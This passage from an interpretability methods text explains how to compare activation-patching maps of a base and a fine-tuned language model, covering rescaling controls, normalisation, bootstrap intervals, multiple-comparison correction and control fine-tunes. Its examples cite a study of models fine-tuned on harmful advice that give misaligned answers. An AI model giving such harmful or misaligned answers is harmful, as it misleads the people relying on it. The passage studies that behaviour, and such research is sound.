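All three layers differ between the base and the fine-tuned model. Doubling the base model's logits reproduces the differences in the middle layer and the layer below, so those two need no further explanation. The layer above may still have really changed. If the logit difference is 4 in the base model's clean run and −4 in its corrupted run, and 8 and −8 in the fine-tuned model's, patching this layer restores 25% of the logit difference in the base model and 45% in the fine-tuned one.

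#### Fitting the factor

The closest precedent comes from work on calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) made post-trained models less confident by dividing their logits by a temperature, chosen to match their probabilities to the base model's. They fitted the temperature only on prompts where the two models chose the same answer, because the other prompts pushed it far too high. This reduced the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for ordinary temperature scaling, which needs the correct answers.

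The rescaled copy needs the reverse adjustment, with a factor $k$ that makes the base model match the fine-tuned one:

$$k = \arg\min_{k>0} \sum_x D_{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{tuned}}(x) \,\|\, \text{softmax}(k\, z_{\text{base}}(x))\bigr)$$

The sum runs over clean prompts $x$, and the probabilities cover only the possible answers. If there are two possible answers and the models prefer different ones, no positive $k$ can make the base model prefer the fine-tuned model's answer, so the best fit for that prompt pushes $k$ towards zero. The researcher should therefore fit $k$ only on prompts where the models agree.

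The choice of prompts can also cause the control to hide a real change. Suppose training on geography doubled the contribution of every component that recalls a place. A factor fitted on geography prompts would be 2, and the control would treat the change as an effect of the measurement. Fitting the factor on unrelated prompts as well would help to reveal this. If it is 2 for geography and 1 for everything else, the model has become either better at recalling places or more confident only about them, and the control doesn't show which. The prompts should also have the same format as the traced ones. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that written-out reasoning can disrupt a model's calibration, so a factor fitted on direct answers may be wrong for answers that follow a chain of reasoning.

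A difference that the rescaled copy fails to reproduce may still come from the output. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested base models at seven sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 5, and changing the temperature did not match the results of fine-tuning. Temperature can sharpen or flatten a model's output distribution, but it can't make a low-ranked output the most likely one. A rescaled base model therefore won't reproduce the effect of a new format token. Adding a constant to that token's logit, fitted in the same way, would cover this case.

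### Dividing by the effect of a full patch

Comparing effects across two models requires a common scale when the models' total effects differ. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) faced this problem in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, which compares interventions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and corrupted the prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples. They then restored the vector at the last position of the prompt, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. This full patch raised the log-probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama.

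They divided the average gain from every other intervention by the average gain from the full patch. Adding a steering vector, a direction meant to make the model perform the task, gave a ratio of 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama. The gains before division were about 2.4 and 2.2, so steering had a slightly larger absolute effect in Qwen but achieved a much larger share of the full patch's effect in Llama. A comparison should report both figures, since either alone could mislead. The two models come from different families and did different tasks, so these results illustrate the method and don't show an effect of fine-tuning.

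If the answer is a single token, the gain from this full patch equals the total effect, because the last layer's vector at the last position determines the next token. With longer answers the two can differ, because later tokens can still depend on the corrupted prompt. Shih and colleagues warn that a score can exceed 1, because the gain from the full patch isn't an upper limit.

#### A ratio of averages, or an average of ratios

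Dividing the gain by the total effect on each prompt and then averaging the results is less stable, because prompts with tiny total effects can dominate. Write $E_i$ for the patching effect on prompt $i$ and $T_i$ for the total effect. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}\cdot\frac{E_i}{T_i}$$

If all the total effects are positive, the ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, and prompts with small total effects get little weight.

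In Haseeb and Tahir's data, the method of averaging affects whether copied heads seem to restore more or less than the full effect. They copied the outputs of three attention heads between models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice, and measured how much of the receiving model's own effect the copied outputs restored. They left out prompts on which that effect was 0.01 or less, but the ratios for single prompts still ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. When they copied from the sports-advice model into the medical-advice model, the average of the ratios was 1.19, which is more than the full effect, but the ratio of the averages they report is about 0.96, which is slightly less.

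The ratio of averages can differ between models even when a patch restores the same share of each prompt's total effect in both. Suppose the patch restores 20% on one prompt and 80% on another. If both total effects are 4 in the base model, the ratio is 50%. If fine-tuning raises the second total effect to 12, the ratio becomes 65%. Using the base model's total effects as weights for both models would remove this difference.

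### Testing the difference prompt by prompt

A difference between two maps needs a margin of error. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report margins of error for one model. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. They patched 160 pairs of prompts in both directions and computed a 95% confidence interval for every layer. At the last position, the interval for logit difference included zero in each of the first 20 layers. Recovery then rose from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27.

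To compare two models, the researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference between them, which a paired bootstrap provides. It draws 160 prompt pairs at random from the original 160, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Each draw must keep both models' results on a pair together, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

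Suppose the average effect is 0.40 in the base model and 0.46 in the fine-tuned one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across the 160 pairs in each. The separate intervals are about ±0.05, so they overlap. If the two models' effects have a correlation of 0.8 across pairs, the interval for the difference is 0.06 ± 0.03, which excludes zero, so a researcher who looked only at the separate intervals would have missed the difference.

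The bootstrap should also keep all results from the same prompt or pair together. Two patching directions for one pair, or ten noise draws for one prompt, aren't independent observations, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. For normalised effects, the researcher should also recalculate the total effects in each resample. Shih and colleagues did this with 2,000 resamples and checked that their denominator, the average gain from the full patch, was positive in every one.

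#### Correcting for the number of cells

A map of 32 layers and 15 positions has 480 cells. If the models are identical and the researcher tests each cell at the 5% level, about 24 cells will seem to differ. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 480, but 2,000 bootstrap draws are far too few to estimate such a small probability. A more practical correction uses the largest deviation anywhere on the map:

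1. For each cell, calculate the average difference between the models and its standard error.
2. Draw a new set of prompts and recalculate every cell.
3. Measure how far each cell moved from its original value, in standard errors, and record only the largest movement.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and find the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below.

A cell counts as different only if its original difference exceeds this threshold. For 480 independent cells, the threshold would be about 3.9 standard errors instead of the usual 2, but it is lower here because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. If the researcher tests all four combinations of corruption and metric, step 3 should cover all four maps.

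A researcher can instead find candidate cells on some prompts and test only those cells on others. In a separate experiment on how a fine-tuned model keeps track of a changing state, Shih and colleagues chose four attention connections using two sets of prompts, then tested them on eight new sets. Disabling the connections removed 69.7% of the effect on the first two sets and 68.4% on the new ones, so the selection hardly inflated the estimate.

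### Control fine-tunes

A bootstrap over prompts shows whether a difference is likely to hold for similar prompts, but not whether it is related to what the model learned. Almost any further training changes the weights, so two maps may differ regardless of what the training data contained. A control fine-tune starts from the same base model and uses the same training method, but with data that shouldn't teach the behaviour being studied.

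Besides their three models trained on harmful advice, Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth on harmless medical advice. In this fourth model, they replaced the outputs of the five attention heads that mattered most in the harmful medical model with those of the original model. This barely changed the preference for harmful answers over harmless ones, which went from −0.151 to −0.147 on ten prompts. In the three harmful models, replacing only the three heads they had in common lowered this preference by between 0.06 and 0.12 on nine other prompts. The comparison is rough because the heads and prompts differ, but it suggests that training on harmless medical advice doesn't give these heads the same role.

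Haseeb and Tahir do not report a causal trace of the harmless model, which leaves a gap in their main argument. Three of the five most important heads were the same in all three harmful models. Random choices from 368 heads would almost never overlap this much, but random choice isn't the right baseline because any training on advice might change these heads the most. Tracing the harmless model in the same way would test that.

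They also replaced randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which is a useful control. In the medical model, replacing the selected heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, while replacing random sets lowered it to 33.5% on average. About a third of the reduction therefore didn't depend on choosing the right heads. In the finance model, replacing random sets slightly raised the rate, so the whole reduction depended on the choice.

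One control gives only a rough idea of ordinary variation. Several would be better, each with a different random seed and about as much training as the model of interest. The researcher would trace each control, record its largest difference from the base model's map, and check whether the model of interest has a larger difference than every control. With 19 controls, this would happen by chance 5% of the time if the model's training data had no special effect. Few researchers will train that many controls, although it is feasible for small models and short runs. Each of Haseeb and Tahir's three harmful models took fewer than 400 training steps.

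Training a control isn't feasible for a chat model whose developer used a long and partly secret training process. Other public fine-tunes of the same base model are a weaker substitute, because they differ in method as well as data. A control also can't rule out measurement effects by itself. Training a model to call tools could change its confidence more than the control training does, so the researcher still needs to compare both fine-tuned models with a rescaled base model.

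### Copying activations between the models

Cross-model patching tests a candidate site in a different way, by asking whether one model can use the other's activation there. The most informative version compares it with an ordinary patch at the same site. The researcher restores the base model's corrupted run twice, once with its own clean activation and once with the fine-tuned model's, and calculates

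$$\frac{F(\text{base corrupted, tuned activation}) - F(\text{base corrupted})}{F(\text{base corrupted, own activation}) - F(\text{base corrupted})}$$

where $F$ is the logit difference. A value near 1 means that the two activations have about the same effect in the base model. If the parallel traces differ at this site but the ratio is near 1, the change probably lies in how later layers use the activation.

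The denominator matters because a patch within a single model often fails too. Shih and colleagues restored the exact clean vector at the last position in only one layer, which produced 1.4% of the full patch's effect in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama. Incompatible activations can't explain the failure, because the source and the receiver were the same model. Without this comparison, a failed transfer at such a site could look like evidence that fine-tuning had changed the representation.

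The test assumes that the two models' activations are compatible, meaning that the same direction and length carry the same information in both. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the base model, but it may have rotated or rescaled the activations together with the weights that use them. The fine-tuned model would then do the same computation in a form the base model can't use. Haseeb and Tahir copied each model's activations back into itself and got the original scores, which is a good check of the code but not of compatibility. A better check is to copy activations between the models on prompts where both give the same answer with similar confidence. If this alone damages the answer, a failed transfer at the candidate site is weak evidence about the computation.

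A successful transfer can also mislead if the copied activation just pushes the model hard towards an answer. The steering vectors that worked in the study by Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the clean and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task scored 0.67, higher than the 0.54 for the correct vector at the same length. So the researcher should check that the copied activation differs from the one it replaces by a normal amount, and that an activation from an unrelated prompt doesn't work as well.
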